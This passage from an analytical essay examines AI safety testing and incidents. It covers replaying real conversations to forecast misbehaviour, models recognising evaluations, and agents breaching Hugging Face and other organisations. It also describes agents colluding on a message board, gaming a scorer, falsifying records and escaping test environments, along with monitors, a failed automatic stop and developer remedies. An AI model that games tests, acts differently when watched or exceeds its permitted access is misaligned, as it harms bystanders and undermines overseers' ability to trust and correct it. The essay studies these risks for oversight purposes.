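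Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would be more accurate than assuming nothing changes from the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It did better where rates had changed a lot, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases, but a developer doesn't know before a release which rates those will be. The replay also estimated rates better than the older tests in 6 of 9 cases. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, though the correction made their method look worse.

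A developer could therefore use a replay to see where a new model is likely to differ from the old one, but shouldn't rely on the exact rate it predicts. If a forecast can be too low by a factor of 21, the real rate could be well above a safety limit even when the predicted rate is just below it.

### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations it had already had with real users. If a misbehaviour was much rarer in these replays than in the original answers, the old conversations couldn't be the cause, so the replay set-up probably was. To see how much the choice of conversations mattered, the researchers then compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers in conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2.

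Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. A forecast for a later ChatGPT release would show whether the fix works.

The conversations also mattered, though less. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changes a model's standing instructions while it is in use, so part of that weekly variation doesn't come from users. Williams and colleagues think they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

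Their figures leave out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, other companies' products that use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also leave out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main results therefore cover consumers having ordinary conversations, not agents, which can do more damage.

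Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. An agent might look at a folder, change a file and send a request to a server. A month later the folder is different, and letting an untested model act on the real server could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' replies. To make the replies realistic, they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the date of the session, examples of past replies and read-only access to network services.

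An AI judge then had to pick the real continuation over a simulated one. Without the extra material, the judge chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it included, the figure was 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. The researchers had improved the simulator over several rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might do better. The test also covered only programmers at one company, for whom OpenAI had complete copies of the code, which it would rarely have for a customer.

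Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the public data, the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in about 64 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This might be accurate enough for a university or a public agency to notice a large change without asking the company for its records.

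The researchers searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for kinds of misbehaviour not already on their list and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of answers, assuming that their search catches anything that appears at least ten times. At ChatGPT's scale, a fault just below that limit could still appear tens of thousands of times a week. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but this is only one success, identified in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

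### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Researchers measure it in several ways, which give different results. They can show a conversation transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it is a test, as Needham and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They can also search the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, either for remarks about being in a test or for "metagaming", reasoning about how the people or programs overseeing the model will judge it.

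Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

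The first row is the most striking but probably the least worrying. Some of these tests are mathematics exams, which are easy to recognise as tests. A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not have considered this while working. The 5 per cent in real use are mostly false alarms, such as requests for homework help.

The other two rows are more serious because they concern what the model considered before it acted. But the figures vary widely between tests. The 26.8 per cent comes from 15 tests. One of them, about sabotaging safety research, supplied more than half of the trials, and the model mentioned a test in 43.7 per cent of those trials. In eight of the other tests it never did. So testers can build scenarios that a model like GPT-5.2 doesn't openly identify as tests. Replays also seem to come close to ordinary use in this respect, which is a good reason to use them even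 if their forecasts are rough.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this possibility, and more when they made it less aware. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

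Evidence from 2026 suggests that models commonly recognise when they are being tested, and increasingly so. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) notes that OpenAI's own tests found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The same tests found that the newer model was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If models write down less of what influences them, measures based on their reasoning will underestimate their awareness of being tested.

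Anthropic tries to get round this by looking inside the model. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of conversations scored that high, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, on the forum LessWrong. The complaint seems fair, because readers can't correct a score if they know only how often it is distorted.

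A small experiment by another LessWrong user shows roughly what such a measurement would look like. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, a line at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without this line and 7 per cent with it, while Fable 5.1 went from 57 per cent to 53. The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing.

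On a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had flaws a model could exploit, though nobody had built it as a trap. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 is about as dishonest as Opus 5.5 away from obvious traps. If so, someone who tested the models only with traps would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had cut cheating by two thirds.

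### What this does to a clean result

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Only the trials in which it didn't recognise one are then evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises a share a of the n trials, the rule of three gives a higher ceiling on the failure rate:

ceiling ≈ 3/((1 − a) × n)

If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 trials and recognises none of them as tests, the ceiling on its rate of misbehaviour outside tests is 0.03 per cent. The ceiling rises to 0.15 per cent if the model recognises 80 per cent of the trials, and to 3 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises them all, the trials set no ceiling. Testers can't make up for this just by running more trials, because they don't know what share of the trials the model recognises. They can count how often a model mentions a test, but they can't reliably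 count how often it notices one without mentioning it. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that this weakens such tests as evidence of alignment (Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

AI models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. On 3 November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six models in a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar situations from real Codex use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being in a test appeared in 57 to 84 per cent of the trials and 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases.

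A model's behaviour seems to have depended on what it thought the test was about. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by a third party, it respected the warning only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The average over all trials was 46.1 per cent. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

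Their result weakens the rule that a bad test result proves more than a good one. A failure still shows that the model can act that way, but a developer can't assume it will do so as often in use. The same doubt applies to AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulated exercises, since the model sometimes suspected the environment was fake.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes them harder to compare. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but recognises twice as many tests, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether it has improved. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but OpenAI has found that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. It warns that models can recognise even replays of real conversations as tests if the simulated replies from tools are inconsistent. Developers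 would therefore have to measure realism again for each new model.

### Uses that no replay contains

A replay of past conversations can't include uses that didn't exist when those conversations took place. Before September 2026, for example, there were no records of customers using OpenAI's always-on dots. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

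A replay also stops after one answer, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. In the researchers' early trials, simulating several further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. This is compatible with Anthropic's argument for testing whole conversations, because many replayed conversations are already long, and average rates depend mostly on ordinary users, while Anthropic is worried about the few who push a model step by step. But the earlier messages in a replay are reactions to the old model. If the new model is more persuasive or more willing to help, people will have conversations with it that they never had with the old one.

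Replaying old conversations will probably miss very rare failures, as any test of limited size does. Researchers can replay more of the dangerous-looking conversations and correct for the imbalance afterwards, but this doesn't help if the danger comes from a new ability that no old conversation calls for, or from attackers using new methods.

People also find new uses for a product that hasn't changed much. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o update was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of only a year before. A test that replayed conversations from spring 2024 would have included relatively few of the people a flattering model was most likely to harm.

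## Whether the incidents so far show systems out of control

Because tests can't show how a system will behave everywhere, many critics argue from what has already gone wrong. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems take significant actions that nobody instructed.
2. Their developers cannot reliably prevent this.
3. Therefore the systems are out of control.

The conclusion follows only if a system counts as out of control whenever its developer can't reliably prevent such actions, and people who agree on the facts may disagree about that. "The systems" must also refer to the same systems in all three lines. A research model in a company's test environment often runs without the safeguards on the chatbot that customers use, so the chatbot won't necessarily fail where the research model did.

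### Six incidents

The table compares six incidents that became public between July 2025 and September 2026, using the same questions for each. The last column rates them on Stix and colleagues' scale, where the mildest degree is a deviation. The ratings are rough because the scale depends on economic damage, which is hard to estimate for most of these incidents.

| Incident | Released or not | Safeguards | Who noticed, and how fast | Harm | Degree of loss of control |
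|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Released chatbot | Those of the public product | The posts were in public view | Hateful content | Deviation |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Mostly an unreleased model, partly GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduced for a test | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI's alert came on 19 July | Stolen credentials, some internal data, four private code repositories | Deviation, though it lasted for days |
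| Anthropic's three breached organisations, from April 2026 | Two named models and an internal one | Safety training on, filters and monitoring off | Anthropic, in a review in late July | Stolen credentials and data, malicious code run on 15 systems | Deviation |
| Australian Medicare portal | Not known | Not known | First observer not known; OpenAI told the agency after 84 days | Access to non-public files | Deviation |
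| ChatGPT users' images | Not known, probably a model in training | Not known | OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in September 2026 | Users' pictures on outside websites | Deviation, but hard to undo if anyone copied them |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 | Unreleased research model | On, but a network filter and the automatic stop failed | Monitoring software within 15 minutes, a person three minutes later | None reported | Deviation |

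Grok is the only clear case of a product misbehaving while the public was using it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 5 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly deployed. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Transformer was also right that neither of OpenAI's July incidents involved a version of AI that regular people can use, because customers could use Sol only with filters that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

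The three breaches in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three models had been through safety training, but none had the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for general release.

The Medicare and image incidents are harder to classify because the main account of both, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, names no model for either. In the first, OpenAI's agents got into a portal for Medicare statistics run by Services Australia, the agency that pays out health and social benefits. In the second, pictures supplied by ChatGPT users appeared on image-hosting sites. The owners of the pictures had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, which suggests that a model in training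 posted them. If so, an unreleased model exposed pictures that a released product had collected.

Most of these incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether the products people use are under control. They still matter to the public because they mostly harmed bystanders. Neither the Australian agency nor the security company whose credentials Mythos 5 took was testing an AI system.

### Actions that nobody instructed

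The Hugging Face breach is the clearest support for the first premise. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The instructions allowed the agent to use only one particular flaw and claimed that it would fail if it used another method. But many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

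OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. It also found that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another stopped because the attack would harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused and left the board, so the same model sometimes behaved differently in much the same situation.

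The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Breaking into another company did not improve their scores, and it looks more like a badly misdirected attempt to pass a test than a plan to escape human control. However, OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is a mild form of the behavior that theorists of power-seeking AI have predicted, in which a system acquires resources because they help with almost any goal.

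METR acknowledges limits to its findings. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

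Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence that AI systems are out of control. Its models had orders to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of information, and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the test environment. The models attacked the wrong targets, but people had told them to attack something and had misinformed them about where they were.

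The three models responded differently to evidence that they weren't in a simulation. Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four separate runs, and in each it continued after eventually recognising in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Of the three cases, the Opus 4.7 runs are the best evidence of an uninstructed action, because by the end the model was no longer acting on a false belief that everything was simulated.

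xAI hadn't asked Grok for antisemitic posts. But according to MIRI, Elon Musk described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated", so users had probably drawn out some of the posts. Under the American agencies' definition, an action that an adversarial user directs does not count as uninstructed.

### Could not, or did not

The second premise is that developers *cannot* reliably prevent such actions. The evidence from the summer's break-ins mostly supports the weaker claim that developers did not prevent them.

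Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. After the breach, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

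Both results come from the company that had the accident. It had improved the monitor using what it learned from that accident, so the monitor could be expected to detect it. The hundredfold reduction also has to be weighed against the number of agents OpenAI launched, which METR puts in the tens of thousands. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. A single agent had been enough to start the message board, though seven agents might never have found one another.

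OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the damaged part of its infrastructure and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages.

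A company that receives an alert, finds the cause and decides to carry on can still stop. The same is true of Anthropic, which never checked whether its test machines could reach the internet and found the breaches only when it reviewed 141,006 old runs. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. These failures are serious, but better procedures would probably have prevented them.

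The training run of 20 September is different because OpenAI had spent the two months since the breach preparing for this kind of event. According to Fortune (2026), its new rules required staff to pause a run immediately if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. In OpenAI's own wording, the rule applies only to the most severe alerts. On 20 September an internal research model got past a network filter and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. The monitoring worked well: it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If the alert counted as severe, that was five times as long as the rule allowed.

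The September incident apparently did the least damage of the six, but it is the best evidence for the second premise. Nobody had switched off the safeguards to test the model's abilities. The company was watching and knew within minutes that something was wrong, but still needed hours to stop it. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI then suspended training, tests and tool use for its most capable models.

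Outsiders can't tell from one failure how often the stop fails, because they rarely hear about the times it works. Detection had also become much faster. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eleven days after the agents reached the internet, compared with a quarter of an hour in September. OpenAI could observe the model and eventually stop it, but not soon enough to meet its own standard.

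Transformer describes an earlier case in which OpenAI did correct a model. An unreleased model published its test results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. But a developer's ability to observe its systems is of little use to the people affected until the developer tells them what it has seen. The public learned of this case at least ten weeks after it happened, and Services Australia heard only after 84 days that agents had been in its portal.

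### Tens of thousands of incidents

The six incidents may not be rare exceptions. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving the two companies' most advanced models. In these incidents, models had, among other things, got round safeguards, set up message boards, left closed test environments and hijacked websites.

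The number comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior. Mother Jones, which also relayed the story, notes that most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. Outsiders therefore can't check the count or sort the incidents by severity.

The number of tests matters as well. Axios' sources pointed out that Anthropic and other labs run hundreds of thousands of them. A company that makes 500,000 runs and sees misbehaviour in 4 per cent will have 20,000 incidents to investigate. Tests can easily produce rates of this order. For two new tests without safeguards, Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't solve without escaping from its closed environment. The model tried to escape or tamper with the environment in 1.5 per cent of runs.

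The rate is much lower if one counts only break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That is roughly 350 times rarer than the attempts in the Opus 5.5 tests. The comparison is crude because the two figures come from different models and tasks, but it shows how much a total depends on the definition of an incident. The Axios count supports the first premise because it suggests that uninstructed actions are common in testing. It provides little evidence about how often they occur with safeguards on, or about what happens to customers.

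Some of the experts Axios interviewed expected later disclosures to be less severe because the companies had improved their controls. Others doubted that any company could prevent all such behaviour, since it would have to anticipate every way a model might go wrong.

### Harm in ordinary conversations

Most people use chatbots, though agents that break into companies get most of the attention. *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful patterns in ordinary use. MIRI quotes the paper's estimate, which MIRI calls conservative, that about 76,000 conversations a day have a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality and 300,000 involve a severely vulnerable user.

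Converting these daily counts into failure rates requires the total number of conversations. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the counts would amount to about one conversation in 1,300 and one in 330. Failures at either rate would be rare for any one user but would still affect a great many people.

The estimate also counts conversations with the *potential* to distort a user's sense of reality, and some of those users will have come to no harm. A user counted as vulnerable might be in a crisis that the chatbot didn't cause and may even be helping with. MIRI cites the numbers as evidence that AI is causing an outbreak of psychosis, but they can't establish the cause, because people who already have delusions also talk to chatbots.

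Individual cases show more convincingly what can happen. MIRI describes a mechanic who started using ChatGPT for translation and help with repairs. The chatbot told him he was "the spark bearer" who had brought it to life, and that he had access to blueprints for teleporters. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed it to say this, and it was a released system with its safeguards on.

Whether that is a loss of control depends on whose control is meant. The mechanic could have stopped the chatbot at any moment, so on most definitions it was under control but behaving badly. Chin and colleagues, who care about people's control of their own affairs, would worry more about the mechanic. Either way, conversations like his are more relevant to the complaint that companies release unfinished systems to millions of people than a break-in during an internal test is.

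### What controlled experiments add

It can be hard to tell what caused an incident, because nobody chose the conditions it happened under. Researchers can choose the conditions of an experiment, which makes causes easier to identify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review by Uuk and colleagues, assesses the quality of 19 such studies. It concerns only systems that would seek power and resist human control, and looks for eight properties that could help them do so: acting independently, copying themselves, pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake, persuading people, exploiting flaws in their reward, resisting shutdown, understanding their own situation, and deceiving people strategically.

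Three authors separately rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether the study measured the right thing. A model that lies in a role-play, for instance, might be deceiving someone or only continuing a familiar kind of story. Content validity is whether the study covered the whole property or just part of it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

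A study rated insufficient on any of the three could support only a "speculative" verdict. One that mostly warranted caution could make a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether its results counted for or against the property. A "highly plausible" verdict required reasonable ratings on at least two of the three.

Of the eight properties, six were rated weakly plausible and none "highly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, while the rating for exploiting rewards rested on two studies that agreed. Self-copying was rated speculative because the only two studies disagreed, and situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. The evidence for loss of control as a whole was rated "weakly plausible".

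That phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, though it can be misread as "unlikely". The main weakness of the evidence was that no study had high external validity. Responsible researchers may never be able to fix this for the most dangerous properties, since they can't, for example, let a model copy itself onto strangers' computers to see whether it would.

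The studies were also chosen partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. They include only work found by August 2025, on systems available by the middle of that year, so nothing from 2026 is covered. The Hugging Face breach happened to have some of the realism that the studies lacked, because the servers and the stolen credentials were real. It strengthens the case that models exploit flaws in how they are scored, even when this does considerable harm to others. However, it was not a controlled experiment, and the agents had fewer safeguards than a public product.

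The verdict on situational awareness is probably the most outdated, since newer models have often recognised tests. Even so, Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and that mistake made it dangerous. A model that is good at spotting tests can also see them where there are none.

### MIRI, Ladish and Newport

MIRI treats incidents like these as early signs that the technology is hard to control. It argues that developers grow their models without understanding them, so when a model misbehaves they can only patch the symptom by trial and error. In its memo, MIRI cites a 2024 case in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise, but a bug kept one of the target computers from starting. The model found a way into the program hosting the test and obtained the answer from there.

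The July breach also began with agents that couldn't complete their tasks as assigned and looked for a workaround. This behavior spoiled a test in 2024 and led to an intrusion into another company two years later. This supports MIRI's view that the same behavior becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that developers hadn't eliminated it in the meantime.

The best reply is that models may be overstepping their boundaries less often. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tried to circumvent boundaries about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and that every attempt was minor and reported by the model itself. In Anthropic's three breaches, only the newest model stopped when it recognised a real target. But Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, and models that recognise tests can look better behaved than they are. Even if a model oversteps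 85 per cent less often, the number of oversteps rises by half if people use it ten times as much. MIRI's prediction about superintelligent machines depends on whether developers can reduce misbehaviour faster than the power and use of their systems grow, and the incidents so far can't settle that.

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, an independent group that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, he called it a sign in Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) that developers don't know how to "reliably control these models" or make them behave as intended. He argued that the models broke out and attacked another company even though they understood that OpenAI didn't want them to.

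The transcripts published a month later largely confirmed that point. They fit less well with his suggestion that the model had escaped before it had any plan for using the internet, and that systems seek such freedom because it helps them pursue their goals. According to the reports by OpenAI and METR, the agents were looking for task-related material almost from the start.

Ladish also expects control to become harder because models will get better at hiding their behaviour. The evidence is mixed. At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, so the agents had some of the necessary skill. But the falsifications that METR found were small trials that the agents ran to deceive the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that people were seldom the intended target.

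OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the strongest evidence against Ladish's claim, since it suggests that the company knew fairly well how to restrain these models and hadn't done so. Ladish could point to the training run of 20 September, when the company tried to restrain a model and failed for two and a half hours. His claim also includes the word "reliably", which makes it much easier to defend than the claim that developers have no control.

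Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, blames the companies. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he describes an agent as a loop in which a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and prompts the model again. He argues that a language model produces plausible text, and a plausible plan needn't be one a sensible person would accept. This leads to invented facts in a chatbot, and to break-ins when a program executes the text with hacking tools for days and nobody checks. He compares this to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog, which then jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars. Nobody would say the dog had gone rogue, he argues, because the owner was a fool to attach the trimmer.

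Much of the record supports him, especially the alert of 27 June. Anthropic likewise considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Experts quoted in the Khaleej Times article suggested remedies that fit his diagnosis, such as cutting the internet connection entirely or treating test environments like laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. One of them, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, added that testers still need to run models with fewer safeguards to learn in advance what the models will be able to do.

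Negligence doesn't explain everything, however. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. When OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during the run and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. A model that has learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards has a problem beyond a tendency to write plausible text, and better containment won't remove that problem. OpenAI already had containment in place in September and was monitoring it.

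Newport also asks why nobody fears that other powerful AI systems, such as Tesla's driving software and AlphaFold, will go rogue. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has no browser or bank card, so it has few opportunities to do anything else. The comparison shows that narrow systems are easier to control, but not that another design could do an agent's general work without the same risk. Newport might well answer that this is a good reason not to have such agents.

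### Facts and words

MIRI, Ladish and Newport agree more than their language suggests. None of them thinks that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, or that it was supervising them properly.

Some of their disagreements are factual. More evidence could show whether newer models overstep less when they don't suspect a test, whether the safeguards on public products would have stopped the July agents, and how often an automatic stop fails. It could also show whether a different kind of system could replace agents built on language models. The answers would change what a company should do next. If Newport is right, it should monitor these agents constantly or stop building them, but if MIRI is right, monitoring will eventually fail.

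The dispute about whether the agents had "gone rogue" is mostly about words. Newport rejects the term because it suggests that a machine has developed its own aims, and he thinks the companies benefit when people are "scared instead of angry". But negligence and a loss of control can occur together. In his example of the dog with the weed trimmer, the dog is out of its owner's control while it damages the cars, and the owner is at fault. Calling an agent out of control doesn't explain why it acted as it did or determine who should pay for the damage.

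Whether the six incidents count as a loss of control also depends partly on the definition. None meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because people stopped the systems or could have stopped them. The Hugging Face breach clearly meets the American agencies' definition of a control incident, and the training run of 20 September probably does too, if getting past the filter counts as significant.

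Whichever definition of "out of control" is used, these findings don't show whether the products that the companies have released meet it. That would require knowing how often a released system takes serious uninstructed actions with its safeguards on. The closest evidence is OpenAI's count of GPT-6 Astra's oversteps, which OpenAI made by replaying its own staff's tasks.

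## What developers can still do after a release

A developer that doesn't know how often a released system fails can still limit the harm by correcting it quickly. This is possible with a hosted system such as ChatGPT, which runs on computers the developer owns or rents. Users send their questions to those computers, so a change there can reach every user within hours.

### From new instructions to a new model

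The fastest repair is usually to change the standing instructions, the text a company puts in front of every conversation. This was OpenAI's first response when its GPT-4o update flattered users in April 2025. New instructions can correct tone, length and some habits, but they don't change the model itself, which may not follow them, as xAI found with Grok. They can also cause new faults. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic changed the instructions for its coding agent, Claude Code, to make it less wordy, after several weeks of internal tests had suggested the change was safe. Later tests showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and the company reversed the change on 20 April, according to Claw Times, a small site that relays Anthropic's own analysis.

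A new filter takes longer to add than a new instruction because the developer has to train and test it. It can block requests that the model would otherwise carry out. But the filter doesn't change what the model is able to do, so a request that the filter misses may still succeed. The filter will also block some harmless requests that look similar to the ones it is meant to stop.

A developer can also limit one account or one feature and leave the rest of the service running. Blocking an abusive account takes moments, though its owner may open another. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that large technology companies have withdrawn some AI features within days of launch. xAI was slower when users of Grok made sexualised images, including of real people, and posted them on X. On 9 January 2026 it restricted the editing of existing images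 to paying customers. Engadget objects in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that this only turned the problem into a premium feature. Five days later, X restricted the digital undressing of real people. Neither step removed the copies people had already saved.

A developer can go back to an earlier version, which removes any fault the new version introduced. OpenAI did this in about a day in April 2025. This works only if the developer has an earlier version without the fault, and users lose any improvements that came with the new one.

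Suspending a model takes an hour or two, so it could come near the top of this list. Companies tend to leave it until late because users also lose everything the model does well. Suspension doesn't fix the problem, but it stops the harm while the developer works on a repair.

Retraining is the slowest remedy and the only one that can change what the model has learned. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers, presumably by training it further. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced, released three weeks earlier, on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the model from August. Its score fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100 on OpenAI's hardest health questions, and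 from 51.73 to 48.68 on a mental health test, where the new score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the old mental health score was equally uncertain, chance would produce a gap that large about once in forty times.

OpenAI's announcement included no comparative figures on flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the exchange was worth it.

### Time to correction

Before a developer can repair a fault, somebody has to notice it, find the cause and decide what to do:

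time to correction = detection + diagnosis + decision + repair

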